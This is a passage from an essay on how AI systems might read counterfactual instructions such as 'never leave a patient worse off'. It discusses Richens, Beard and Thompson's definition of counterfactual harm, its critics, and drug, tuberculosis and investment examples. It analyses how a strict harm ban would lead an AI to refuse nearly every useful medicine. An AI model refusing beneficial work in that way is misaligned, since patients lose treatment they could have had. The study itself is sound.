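Training on human text does provide such a reward. People often write counterfactuals, in inquests, match reports and history books, and predicting them well requires some understanding of what their writers hold fixed. What writers hold fixed is partly a matter of convention, as the post *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* argues. Its examples come from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts money in boxes according to what it expects you to choose. "The first box always contains $1000" suggests that the money would be there whatever you did, while "The first box contains $1000" may describe only the actual situation.

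A language model can learn these conventions much as it learns grammar. But the post describes the resulting notion of a counterfactual as "meaningful (but non-unique)", and people in the experiments on switches and hormones often disagreed after reading the same words. A system that had learned the full range of human readings would still have to work out which one a speaker intended, and then act on it. It could correctly predict what a doctor means by "worse off" while pursuing a goal that its training had defined differently.

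Everyday tasks also push an AI towards human readings of counterfactuals. As the interest rate example showed, planning calls for interventions and diagnosis for backtracking, so any system that both plans and diagnoses needs both readings, as people do.

This pressure does not determine how far back to go or what stability parameter to use. If the parameter depends partly on effort, as Rehder and colleagues suggest, an AI system could easily settle on a different value than people do.

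### Would different agents share a measure of similarity?

Backtracking, or choosing among several interventions, requires some measure of how far each imagined world is from the actual one. The LessWrong post *Distance Functions are Hard* warns researchers not to expect to find such a measure. Its author sees no principled way to say which of the worlds where Lincoln escapes assassination is closest to ours, and suspects that the right measure is "inherently value-laden", in which case giving an AI system the human measure would be as hard as giving it human values.

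One commenter replied that machines can learn measures of distance that nobody can write down. Face-recognition systems do this, but they can learn from pairs of photographs known to show the same person. No equivalent data exists for a world where Lincoln survived the shooting. The only feedback is human judgment, so a system could learn which worlds people consider close, and where they disagree, but it couldn't check whether those people were right.

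In a bolder reply, one commenter imagined a superintelligent system for every possible goal. The commenter argued that almost all of these systems could agree on a single measure and use it in their thinking with almost no disadvantage, although they could never agree on a goal. Someone objected that "almost all" already assumes a way of weighting goals, which is itself a value judgment. Another person doubted that any measure is neutral, because what seems similar depends on what one can do and cares about. The first commenter answered that if the shared measure biased a system's conclusions, the system could compensate.

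The claim is plausible for a measure that only organises a system's thinking, just as two engineers can use the same map to plan different roads. But it offers little assurance that the systems will agree on counterfactuals, because they can share a measure and still reach different conclusions if each corrects for it whenever it gets in the way. The disadvantage of sharing also stops being negligible when a goal depends on what would have happened, because changing the measure then changes what counts as success. Even if all these systems agreed, their measure might not be the one people use.

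Another commenter denied that there has to be a best measure, since a pilot needs the distance by air and a driver needs the travel time. In the Lincoln example, this commenter would start from what one could reasonably have expected before the assassination. On this view, much of the problem is again choosing the right reading for the task, which human text can help with, but this does not help where the disagreement is about the equations.

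### One drug and two verdicts

Disagreement about equations would matter if someone told an AI system never to leave a patient worse off than they would have been without treatment. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

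Now suppose there is only one drug, and two AI systems have the same trial data, in which 80% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it. System A believes the drug works like the first treatment, and System B believes it works like the second.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover only with the drug | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who recover only without the drug | 0% | 10% |
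| Verdict under the instruction | Prescribe | Refuse |

System B gets 10% by assuming that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would have died anyway, so half of the 20% it kills would have lived. If each system treats 1,000 patients, about 800 of System A's and 500 of System B's will recover. If a patient dies after taking the drug, System A would calculate that the patient would certainly have died without it, while System B would calculate an even chance of survival.

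A larger trial of the same kind would not settle this. Neither would a post-mortem showing that the drug had killed someone, since the drug might kill only patients too frail to have survived the disease. Both systems read the instruction the same way, intervening on the treatment and holding everything about the patient fixed.

### The definition of counterfactual harm and its critics

Richens, Beard and Thompson define the harm an action did as the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. Cases where the person would have been worse off count as zero harm, not as negative harm:

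harm = expected value of max(0, U* − U)

Here U is how well off the person actually is, and U* is how well off they would have been under the default. The definition of benefit swaps U and U*. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of the drug is 0 for System A and 0.1 for System B.

The definition fits a common intuition that doctors should prefer the first treatment, because nobody who takes it would have done better without it. To let an AI system act on this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × harm from its usual score, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. An absolute ban on harm is like an infinite λ. When λ is 0, the systems agree despite their different models, because benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average outcomes, which is 0.3 for both. System B would still prescribe the drug for any λ below 3, since 0.8 − 0.1λ then exceeds the 0.5 it could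 expect without treatment.

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a model, based on trial data, of how the drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered it to 17.3 mg. They report that a reduced dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm while losing 2% of the benefit to symptoms. But, as in De Lara's dose example, these figures depend on equations that can't be checked with a trial that gives each patient one dose.

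Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this notion with *interventionist harm*, which means choosing a treatment with a worse expected outcome for patients with the same known characteristics. They endorse neither approach but raise two difficulties for the counterfactual one. The first is that when the outcome is death, a rule that considers anything besides the number of deaths will generally allow more deaths, as System B's refusals do. A defender can reply that it is worse for a doctor to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. The second difficulty is that, except in extreme cases, nobody can ever find out which deaths the doctor caused and which the doctor failed to prevent, so patients can't judge whether the policy served them well.

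Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller objected to leaving counterfactuals out of such decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that people who accept counterfactual definitions and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". That is reassuring for ordinary medicine, but the two approaches lead to different decisions when harm is given far more weight than benefit, as it is by an instruction never to make anyone worse off.

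Avoiding counterfactual harm can also lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
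| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

Death is the worst outcome, followed by extensively drug-resistant, multidrug-resistant and latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment, so they help at least as many as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment, so a hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with a worse policy than it started with.

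The circle arises because the example counts how many patients do worse, not how much worse, and changes the baseline between trials. Richens and colleagues measure the size of the loss and compare every option with one default, so each option gets a single score and no circle can form. But whether an option counts as harmful then depends on the default. They suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging negligence, and a new drug could be harmless compared with a placebo but harmful compared with standard practice.

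*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition that adds a default level of well-being to the causal model. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and another action would have left them better off. If a surgeon saves a patient's life but leaves him with a limp that a different operation would have avoided, this definition can count the surgery as harmful, even though the patient is better off than he would have been with no treatment.

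### Remedies and their costs

An instruction could state which reading of the counterfactual is meant: "Compare the patient's outcome with what would have followed a placebo given at the same moment, with their earlier health and everything else that affects their response unchanged." This rules out some serious errors. Suppose doctors give a drug only to severe cases. A system that backtracked from "had she not been treated" might conclude that the patient would have had a mild case and recovered, and so blame the drug for her death. A system with a stability parameter of 0 would conclude that even sugar pills are harmful. If half of patients die with or without the pill, it would conclude that half of those who died after taking it would have lived without it.

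Stating the reading requires someone to anticipate each choice and write it down, and ordinary instructions are rarely that detailed. It also does not reconcile Systems A and B, which already share a reading.

A system could act on bounds by considering every causal model that fits the data instead of relying on one. In the example, the share of patients who die with the drug but would have lived without it could be zero and can't exceed 20%, because only 20% die with the drug. Even at 20%, prescribing the drug scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, which is more than 0.5 as long as λ is below 1.5. Systems A and B could then agree to prescribe it without settling which of them is right.

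For larger values of λ, they need a further rule. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the usual rules can give different decisions, and this happens here when λ is 2:

- Choosing the option with the best worst case means refusing the drug, since prescribing it could score as little as 0.4.
- Minimising the greatest possible regret means prescribing it. Prescribing could turn out to be worse by 0.1, but refusing could turn out to be worse by 0.3.

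An absolute ban on harm works worst. The bounds can rule out harm only if everyone recovers with the drug or nobody recovers without it, so a system that needed proof that a drug was harmless would refuse almost every useful medicine. Sawant and Stensrud add that the bounds are often too wide to be useful when outcomes are more varied than life or death.

More data can narrow the bounds on harm. Sarvet and Stensrud show that data on patients who chose their own treatment raise the lower bound in exactly the cases where a patient's own preference is useful for choosing a treatment. Such data are therefore worth collecting even if one rejects counterfactual harm.

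One remedy is to define the goal by interventional probabilities, for example by instructing the system to choose the treatment with the best expected outcome. Systems A and B would both prescribe the drug, and anyone could check the result by counting recoveries. The theorems about capable agents also support this remedy, since they show that an agent must know these probabilities to succeed.

Someone still has to say how good each outcome is. In the tuberculosis example, Sawant and Stensrud give two scales that both rank the outcomes in the agreed order. Strong antibiotics are the best treatment and no treatment is the worst on one scale, but the ranking of treatments is reversed on the other. An AI system that had learned the wrong scale could do as much damage as one with the wrong equations, but people can inspect and debate a scale.

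This remedy also removes any distinction between the two treatments that Richens and colleagues began with. One could add a penalty for deaths after the second treatment, but they prove that, under mild conditions, no objective without counterfactuals avoids needless harm after every change in how actions affect outcomes. They call harm needless when another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. This limitation matters to someone who cares about counterfactual harm, but the method Richens and colleagues propose avoids it only by using the correct equations, which the data may not provide.

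Sometimes the equations are not in doubt. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the stake by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. One that also penalises variability never makes the clever trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. One that penalises counterfactual harm enough makes the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Provided the assistant's trades don't move the market, anyone can look up what her original investment would have earned, so two systems told not to leave her worse off could follow that instruction in the same way.
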